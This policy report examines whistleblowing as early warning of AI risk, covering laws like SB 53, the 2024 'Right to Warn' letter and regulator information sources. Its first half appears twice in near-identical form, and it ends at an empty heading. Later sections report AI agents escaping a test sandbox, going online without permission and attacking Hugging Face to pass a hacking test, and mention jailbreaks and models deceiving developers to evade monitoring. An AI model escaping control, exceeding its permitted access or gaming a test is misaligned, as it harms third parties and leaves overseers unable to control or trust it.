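# Insider reporting as an early warning of AI risks

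## What insider reporting is and how a warning reaches a regulator

Insider reporting, usually called whistleblowing, is when someone with inside knowledge of a company warns others about a danger or a breach of rules there. The warning can be anything from a talk with a manager to a story in a newspaper. The United States has specific federal statutes for people who report dangers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food production. It has no such statute for people who work on artificial intelligence, although employees, academics and some officials have argued since 2024 that inside reports matter more in this industry than in most.

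Advocates of insider reporting claim that insiders can tell an authority about a danger in an AI system before the authority's own oversight would find it. This is true only if insiders learn of the danger first and their information reaches an official who can use it in time.

An insider is anyone who learns about a company's conduct as an employee, contractor, investor, officer or board member. An insider makes an internal report by raising a concern with managers, a compliance office or the board, and an external report by taking it outside the company to an authority, a legislator, a non-profit or the press. A tip is unsolicited information about a danger or breach that anyone, insider or outsider, gives to an authority. A channel is an established route, such as a hotline or an encrypted inbox, through which a company or an authority receives and answers reports.

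Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, harassment, legal threats or loss of pay or shares because of a report. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for lawmakers from a non-profit that supports AI insiders, also counts less obvious measures such as punitive transfers, reduced duties and withheld training.

A precursor is a weakness, such as missing monitoring, that makes an accident more likely. In AI the accident might be a loss-of-control incident, in which a system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time. Lead time is the time from the first report of a problem to either the harm or the date an authority would otherwise have learned of the problem. Suppose an engineer reports a fault in March, inspectors would have found it in May, and it injures people in September. The lead time is six months measured to the harm and two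 months measured to the inspectors' discovery. The claim about AI concerns the second kind of lead time, which nobody can observe directly because it depends on what would have happened without the report.

### A skipped test, step by step

In an invented example, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has a published safety policy that requires it to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The test is due on 1 March, and the company plans to release the model on 29 March. The testing team falls behind schedule, the company keeps the release date, and nobody runs the test. The skipped test is a precursor even though no one has come to harm and perhaps no one will.

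Somebody first has to notice the problem. On 5 March an engineer looks for the results and finds an empty folder. The warning can fail at this point if the company divides the work so finely that each team assumes another has dealt with the matter. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a paper that argues for stronger legal protection, reports a related failure at Boeing. Several employees had each seen safety hazards but did not know of one another, so none of them could describe the whole pattern.

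Then the engineer has to recognise the gap as serious. An empty folder has innocent explanations, and she spends a week ruling them out. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, points out that concerns about AI are often less clear-cut than accounting fraud or bribery. Asking an outside expert would help, but it could breach her duty of confidentiality. Koch's organisation runs a service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential material. Under the legal standard that Ganz and Koch recommend, she does not need to be certain, as long as a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe the same in her place.

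On 12 March she tells her manager. The campaigners expect most AI staff to start this way, because research and engineering run on discussion and Silicon Valley companies are used to settling concerns internally. A warning can also do the most good with the least disruption at this stage. If the company runs the test late or postpones the launch, the danger passes and no authority needs to hear of it. Such successes usually leave no public trace, so counting only external reports underrates what insiders achieve.

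The manager may also fail to pass the concern on, or answer that the leadership has accepted the risk. Ganz and Koch therefore want an anonymous internal channel governed by the board and independent of executives and company lawyers. The person who reported would get monthly updates, though with 17 days left before the launch, even a monthly update could come too late. Employees may also be afraid to use official channels. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who told an anonymous survey that these channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". They do not say how many respondents agreed.

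On 22 March the manager replies that the launch will go ahead, and the engineer considers reporting outside the company. She has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and her evidence may contain trade secrets. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by legal researchers at LawAI, explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If skipping the test broke no law, she cannot count on that immunity.

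She may also not know where to report a concern. Another respondent in the same survey had never heard of a government channel and thought that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements. Laboratory staff may know more since *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) set out the Californian and European rules for them. Ganz and Koch say that the main deterrent is instead the belief that no action will follow, but they cite no data to support this.

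She sends her tip on 26 March. The authority then has to triage incoming tips, sorting them by urgency, credibility and its own power to act, and check what she wrote. Officials without technical knowledge may be unable to tell a missing test from a renamed file. They will also have questions, and they cannot ask them if the tip is an anonymous letter with no return address. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments to the state, favours a designated hotline or office, partly because people who take a personal risk want some assurance that officials will use the information.

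Deadlines for responding to a report help, but they can still allow the response to come after a launch. The European Union's whistleblowing directive, which Ganz and Koch present as a model, allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. In the invented case, the acknowledgement could arrive on 2 April, four days after the launch, and the feedback in the summer.

Finally, the authority has to act. Even if it believes the tip, it may have no rule to enforce, which depends largely on the jurisdiction. According to Brookings, SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, requires a company to publish a transparency report with the results of its catastrophic risk assessments before it releases a model. If the company skipped a test, the report might contain an omission or a false statement that officials could pursue. Elsewhere, officials may be able to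 do little more than write to the company and ask about the test.

Since each step depends on the ones before it, the chances multiply. If a warning has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the six steps, about 26 per cent of warnings get through. Making one step perfect raises the figure to only 33 per cent. These numbers are also invented, and some insiders go straight to an authority without telling a manager, but they show why a ban on dismissals could change little where officials cannot understand the tip. Delays also add up. Although the engineer wasted very little time, 25 of the 28 days between the missed test and the launch had passed before any official could read her message.

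### Tips, incident reports, bug reports and leaks

Regulators also learn of problems from the companies. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language and state whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. The state may pass the report to other authorities, but the report is exempt from the California Public Records Act, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes.

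Unlike a tip, a compulsory report of this kind comes from the company after something has happened, and the company makes the initial judgement about whether the event qualifies. A skipped test would probably not qualify, because it is a precursor to an incident. Duties to report are also easy to neglect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. According to the law firm Sidley, members of the public may also use the Californian mechanism to report a critical safety incident, so an insider's tip could arrive through it.

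A bug report usually comes from a security researcher outside the company, who probes a finished product and tells the developer about a flaw. The report can also help other developers, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) often works on other companies' models too. But the researcher sees only how the model behaves, and can't see which tests the company ran before selling it. Many companies' terms of service also forbid such probing. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue good-faith testers.

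A leak to the press is an external report but not a tip, because the insider gives the information to a journalist and officials read it when everyone else does. Officials may also be unable to question the source. LawAI adds a danger particular to AI, that public details of a harmful capability could help others reproduce it. Ganz and Koch advise American lawmakers against protecting public disclosures, arguing that such protection has no precedent in the country, although international practice allows it when the danger is grave or the wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed. Some insiders would still go to the press. A third survey respondent thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel if one had existed.

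### Where the claim about AI comes from

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six stayed anonymous, TIME reported. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

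The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are. The companies have only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and the signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily. Until there is effective government oversight, the signatories argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements prevent these employees from speaking out, and ordinary whistleblower law does not help enough because it mainly "focuses on illegal activity", while many of the risks are not yet regulated.

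## What insider reporting is and how a warning reaches a regulator

In insider reporting, usually called whistleblowing, someone who knows a company from within warns others about a danger or a breach of rules there. The warning can be anything from a talk with a manager to a story in a newspaper. The United States has special federal statutes for people who report dangers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food production. It has none for people who work on artificial intelligence, although employees, academics and some officials have argued since 2024 that the industry needs insider reports.

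Proponents of insider reporting claim that insiders can warn an authority of a danger in an AI system before the authority's own oversight would find it. This requires that insiders learn of the danger first and that their information reach an official who can use it in time.

An insider is anyone who learns of a company's conduct through work, a contract, an investment or an official position such as a board seat. An insider makes an internal report by raising a concern with managers, a compliance office or the board, and an external report by raising it outside the company with an authority, a legislator, a non-profit or the press. A tip is unsolicited information about a danger or breach that anyone, insider or outsider, gives to an authority. A channel is the set route by which a company or an authority receives and answers reports, such as a hotline or an encrypted inbox.

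Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, harassment, legal threats or loss of pay or shares because of a report. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, also includes less obvious measures such as punitive transfers, reduced duties and withheld training.

A precursor is a weakness that makes an accident more likely, such as missing monitoring. In AI, the accident might be a loss-of-control incident, in which a system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time. Lead time is the time from the first report of a problem to either the harm or the date an authority would otherwise have learned of the problem. Suppose an engineer reports a fault in March, inspectors would have found it in May, and it injures people in September. The lead time is six months if measured to the injuries and two months if measured to the inspection.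 The claim about AI concerns the second measure, which nobody can observe directly because the report was made and nobody can see when inspectors would have found the fault without it.

### A skipped test, step by step

In an invented example, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has published a safety policy that requires it to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The test is due on 1 March, and the company plans to release the model on 29 March. The testing team falls behind schedule, the company keeps the release date, and nobody runs the test. The skipped test is a precursor, even though no one has come to harm and perhaps no one will.

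A warning begins when somebody notices a problem. On 5 March an engineer looks for the results and finds an empty folder. The warning can fail at this first step if the company divides the work so finely that each team assumes another has dealt with the matter. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a paper that argues for stronger legal protection, describes a related failure in aviation. Several Boeing employees had each seen safety hazards, but they did not know of one another, so none of them could describe the whole pattern.

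Then the engineer has to recognise the gap as serious. An empty folder can have innocent explanations, and she spends a week ruling them out. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, points out that concerns about AI can be less clear-cut than accounting fraud or bribery. Asking an outside expert would help, but it could breach her duty of confidentiality. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, runs a service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential material. The legal standard that Ganz and Koch recommend would require only that a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe the same in her place, so she would not need to be certain.

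On 12 March she tells her manager. *Call on AI Companies* expects AI staff to start this way, because research and engineering depend on discussion and many Silicon Valley organisations usually settle concerns in-house. A warning can also do the most good at this step, with the least disruption. If the company runs the test late or postpones the launch, the danger passes and no authority needs to hear of it. Such a success may leave no public trace, so anyone who counts only external reports will underestimate what insiders achieve.

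The manager may also do nothing about the concern, or answer that the leadership has accepted the risk. Ganz and Koch therefore want an anonymous internal channel that the board governs, independent of executives and company lawyers, with monthly updates to the person who reported. With 17 days left before the launch, even a monthly update could come too late. Fear may also discourage reporting. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". They do not say how many respondents agreed.

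On 22 March the manager replies that the launch will go ahead, and the engineer considers reporting externally. She has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and her evidence may contain trade secrets. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If skipping the test broke no law, she cannot count on that immunity.

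An insider may also not know where to report a concern. Another respondent in the same survey knew of no government channel and thought that using one would have broken confidentiality agreements. Staff may be better informed since *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarised the Californian and European rules for people working at AI laboratories. Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent is instead the belief that no action will follow, but they cite no data for that ranking.

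She sends her tip on 26 March. The authority must then triage incoming tips, sorting them by urgency, credibility and its own power to act, and check what she wrote. Officials without technical knowledge may be unable to tell a missing test from a misplaced file. They will also have questions, which they cannot ask her if her letter is anonymous and has no return address. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments to the state, favours a designated hotline or office, partly because people who take a personal risk want some assurance that officials will use the information.

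Deadlines for responding to a report help, but they can be too long to bring a response before a launch. The European Union's whistleblowing directive, which Ganz and Koch present as an example, allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. In the invented case, the acknowledgement could arrive on 2 April, four days after the launch, and the feedback in the summer.

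Finally, the authority has to act, but even if it believes the tip, it may have no rule to enforce, depending on the jurisdiction. According to Brookings, SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, requires a company to publish a transparency report before it releases a model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. If the company skipped a test, the report might omit it or make a false statement about it, which would give officials something to pursue. In other jurisdictions, officials may be able to do little more than write to the company and ask about the test.

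Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. If a warning has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the six steps, about 26 per cent of warnings reach the end. Making one step perfect raises the figure to only 33 per cent. These numbers are invented too, and some insiders go straight to an authority without telling a manager, but a ban on dismissals could still change little where officials cannot understand the tip. Delays also add up. Although the engineer wasted very little time, 25 of the 28 days between the missed test and the launch had passed before any official could read her message.

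### Tips, incident reports, bug reports and leaks

Regulators also learn of problems from the companies. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The report must give the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was linked to internal use of a model, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. The state may share the report with other authorities, but the report is exempt from the California Public Records Act, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes.

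Unlike a tip, a compulsory report of this kind comes from the company, which writes it after something has happened and makes the first judgement about whether the event qualifies. A test that nobody ran would probably not qualify, because it could lead to an incident but is not one itself. Companies and professionals also neglect duties to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. According to the law firm Sidley, members of the public may use the same Californian mechanism to report a critical safety incident, so an insider's tip could also arrive through it.

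A bug report usually comes from a security researcher outside the company, who probes a finished product and tells the developer about a flaw. The report can also help other developers, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) may work on their models too. The researcher can see how the model behaves but not which tests the company ran before releasing it. Companies' terms of service often forbid such probing. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test AI systems in the public interest.

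A leak to the press is an external report but not a tip, because the insider gives the information to a journalist and officials read it when everyone else does. Officials may have no way to question the source. LawAI also warns of a danger particular to AI, since public details of a harmful capability could help others reproduce it. Ganz and Koch advise American lawmakers against protecting public disclosures because, they say, such protection has no precedent in the United States. International practice does allow it where the danger is urgent or grave, or where wrongdoing persists unaddressed. Some insiders might still choose to go to the press. One survey respondent quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel had one existed.

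### Where the claim about AI comes from

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and that six stayed anonymous. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

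The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are. They said the companies have only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and they did not trust all of the companies to share it voluntarily. Until there is effective government oversight, the signatories argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing their concerns. The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects employees too little, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

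The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid or punish risk-related criticism, as OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened to do. It would set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. It would support open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. Finally, it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. In return, the signatories accepted that employees should try the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed.

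Their argument was about accountability. They gave a reason to expect cases in which staff see a danger that officials miss, and they identified a legal gap that others could check. They did not describe a specific case or say that employees would warn a government sooner than its own inspectors would.

The size of the gap varied from state to state. LawAI gives the example of a company that deploys a model even though its own tests show that the model, after a little jailbreaking, gives excellent help with bioweapons. California's general whistleblower statute would not protect an employee who told the government, unless the deployment broke some law or regulation. The employee would have a better case in Illinois, where the law covers good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A very broad rule, however, could let a company hire a rival's staff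 and obtain the rival's secrets under the pretext of whistleblowing.

SB 53 has since narrowed the gap in California by covering risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for protection. A bill in Congress would protect reports about a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026).

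Two months after the letter, *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, repeated the letter's first principle almost word for word as a way to make AI rules easier to enforce. The California Report followed in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. In it, Bommasani and colleagues observe that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices is what developers choose or have to disclose, and they present protecting insiders as a way to check those disclosures, under the motto "trust but verify". They also describe the invented engineer's situation, writing that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol may clearly pose a risk without violating any existing law. They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk,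 as is already done in parts of cybersecurity.

The historical comparison is with the energy industry, where researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly cast doubt on such projections. This supports the idea that people inside a company can know of a danger that the public does not. It is weaker evidence that they will report the danger, since the knowledge stayed largely inside the company for years.

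The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, runs an online tool for tips from people with professional ties to AI providers. They can answer questions anonymously through the tool's inbox. The Commission writes on the tool's page that whistleblowers can help the office detect potential violations "early on", including some that "might otherwise go undetected". The page gives no figures, and the statement covers only breaches of the Act. Wilson and colleagues make a stronger claim, that whistleblowing speeds up detection and correction more than external monitoring does, but they base this on earlier research rather than on AI cases.

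On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers for confidential tips about dangerous or potentially illegal conduct, according to Gurrieri (2026), *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. The state's law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Until then, her office can rely on data-security law and its general powers over fraud, hacking and other illegal conduct, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). In November, the office announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit and was still looking for lawyers to staff it (Legal 500, *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026).

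### The kinds of evidence

No available evidence measures the lead time of insider reports across many AI cases, so the claim that they give early warning has to rest on indirect evidence. Official documents show what a regulator can demand or inspect, and therefore what it would have to learn from someone else. Formal models can be used to work out, from stated assumptions, when an insider gains by reporting and how far an official should believe the report. Statistics and experiments can test some of those assumptions on real employees, though a finding about fraud may not apply to a danger that breaks no law.

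Agencies that take tips record numbers, delays and outcomes, but they can't record warnings that never reached them. Case histories from other industries provide dates that can be used to calculate a lead time. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) collects cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. All the cases concern whistleblowers, which leaves out people who saw a danger and kept quiet. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when researchers can study only some cases, such as famous or successful ones. The AI cases from 2024 to 2026 are the most relevant to whether insider reporting gives early warning of AI risks, but there are few of them. Where the harm that an insider feared has not happened, there is also no date of harm from which to calculate a lead time.

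## What regulators can and cannot learn without insiders

A regulator can learn about dangers at an AI company without a tip from an insider. It can read what the company publishes, receive mandatory incident reports, use outside test results, demand documents, and hear from people harmed by the company's systems. A tip gives early warning only if it arrives before these other sources would have revealed the same problem.

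Three obstacles limit what the other sources reveal. Large AI models are hard to interpret, so even someone with full access to a model may be unable to tell what it will do. Much of the riskiest work happens during training and testing, before a release triggers most disclosure duties. The company also chooses much of what outsiders see. An insider can see what the company withholds and observe unreleased models, but may find them as hard to interpret as anyone else does.

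### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find material there that would help them pass the test. OpenAI later published a technical report with the dates of its own discoveries, and *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives Hugging Face's account.

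| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and responders trace it to a hacking test | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone or something has taken over an internal software service | Incident responders, though their leaders do not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
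| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | Law enforcement and the public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |

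Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July without realising that its own agents had carried it out. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in its investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its agents were responsible. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI, too, had heard of the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

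It is less clear when OpenAI first spoke to an authority. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, but it gives no date. Officials had therefore learned of the attack from the victim by 16 July, after the harm was done, and knew of OpenAI's part in it by 21 July at the latest.

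People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A tip on 26 May would have come 46 days before the break-in and 56 days before OpenAI's announcement. A tip on 27 June would have come 14 days before the break-in and 24 days before the announcement. These are upper limits on the warning a tip could have given. A tip in May could only have described agents leaving each other notes and going online without permission, and an official would have had to work out where that might lead. Even OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew the system far better than any official, decided on 27 June that the test did not have to stop.

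*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Two OpenAI employees had also warned executives, as described later with the other warnings from inside AI companies.

### What companies publish

Regulators can most easily learn from what companies must publish on their websites. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report for each new model, which they may include in a system card, a document about the model's abilities, risks and test results.

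A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the hacking in July, so it would never have had to publish a transparency report on it.

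SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Officials could learn from these summaries about a model that the public never sees. But the developer both makes the assessment and writes the summary. The timing is also a limit, since only about six and a half weeks passed between the first internal sighting in May and the attack in July, half the usual three-month interval.

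Published documents can be enough to show that a company has broken a promise. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) explains the group's case in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. The group found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

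OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work, and that the May framework explained how its practices met particular legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

This comparison required no inside access, so an authority with enough staff could have made it on the day of each release. The Midas Project published its analysis at least ten weeks after the first release. But regulators cannot tell from public documents whether OpenAI assessed loss of control and left the result out, or never assessed it. A member of the testing team would know, so an official could usefully ask an insider about the missing tiers.

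### What companies must report

Regulators could in principle learn about incidents before a model is released through compulsory reports, because SB 53 requires these even when an incident involves only internal use. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is imminent danger. But both deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident, so neither applies to incidents it hasn't noticed.

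The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or a loss of control counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets a high threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

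One other kind of incident is reportable even if no one is injured: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, so a lawyer could at least argue that the attack qualified. SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such deception. KQED treats the exception as covering OpenAI's test, but that test measured hacking, and the exception's wording does not clearly cover it.

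European deadlines are shorter for some events. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two, as Kodama and Chen explain. These companies must also send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it is uncertain how far the European rules cover an attack driven mainly by an internal prototype, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in OpenAI's commercial line, was also involved.

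Members of the public can use the same Californian system to report critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it does not have to review those from the public. An insider who used the public form would have no assurance that anyone would read the report, even if it contained better information than the company had supplied. SB 53 gives some employees a separate, protected route to the Attorney General, which the next section covers.

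### Tests by public institutes and outside evaluators

Private evaluators and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models, often before release. Their results give regulators evidence about a model's abilities that does not come from the developer. Under the EU Code, developers should normally engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. Kodama and Chen describe what evaluators should receive where appropriate, including versions of the model with few safeguards, records of its written reasoning, and a recommended minimum of 20 business days before release.

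Twenty business days is enough time to find a dangerous ability and may be enough to delay a launch. But a test of the finished model can miss what went wrong while the company was training it. The test also shows only how the model behaved on the evaluator's tasks, and nobody can yet understand a model's internal workings well enough to be sure how it will behave on other tasks.

The investigation of the July attack shows how a company can limit what even independent experts examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, to analyse only the events from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis covered how the agents collaborated. The internal sighting in May and the alert of 27 June fell outside the agreed period, so anyone asking whether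 staff could have given earlier warning had to rely on OpenAI's own 37-page report, which was released the same day and disclosed both events.

### Subpoenas and the California complaint

An authority can also order a company to hand over documents. In August, fifteen state attorneys general led by Iowa's wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve all potentially relevant records and ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served its own subpoena at the end of September, more than ten weeks after the attack (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

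On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

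The figure of 80 is the number of cases OpenAI reported to the state, not the number of cyberattacks investigators have confirmed, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to the complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both counts use the same definition, the public had heard of about a third of the cases.

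The state's inquiries therefore produced something that no system card or incident report had shown, but the state says they produced little else. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta says the true extent of the violations remains unknown because of the company's lack of transparency.

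OpenAI disputes this. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information. The Associated Press also quotes him on the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. In these statements, OpenAI answers the charge of obstruction only in general terms, and the court may have to decide how much the subpoenas required it to produce.

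A subpoena works best when officials know what to ask for. A demand for everything about losses of control leaves OpenAI's lawyers room to argue about scope. An official who had heard from an insider about the 27 June alert could demand the record of that alert and the names of those who saw it. Even if OpenAI resisted, a judge could see exactly what it had withheld.

### Complaints from people outside

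Hugging Face was an outside source, and the fastest one in this case. Victims can report immediately and owe the AI company no confidentiality. But they report after the harm has begun, and may see the damage without knowing its cause. Hugging Face could describe thousands of automated actions on its systems but not identify the model behind them.

Other outsiders can learn about a wider range of incidents from public material. In November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over the danger from their models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites news reports from September and October about agents that allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The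 plaintiffs had to wait until a company, a victim or a journalist made these incidents public.

The Midas Project had an easier task, because it alleged a fault in the published documents. Outsiders can readily notice when a company hasn't published something it promised. They are much less able to detect an event on a private server, which leaves no trace outside unless the agent reaches someone else's system.

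### Whether stronger oversight would replace tips

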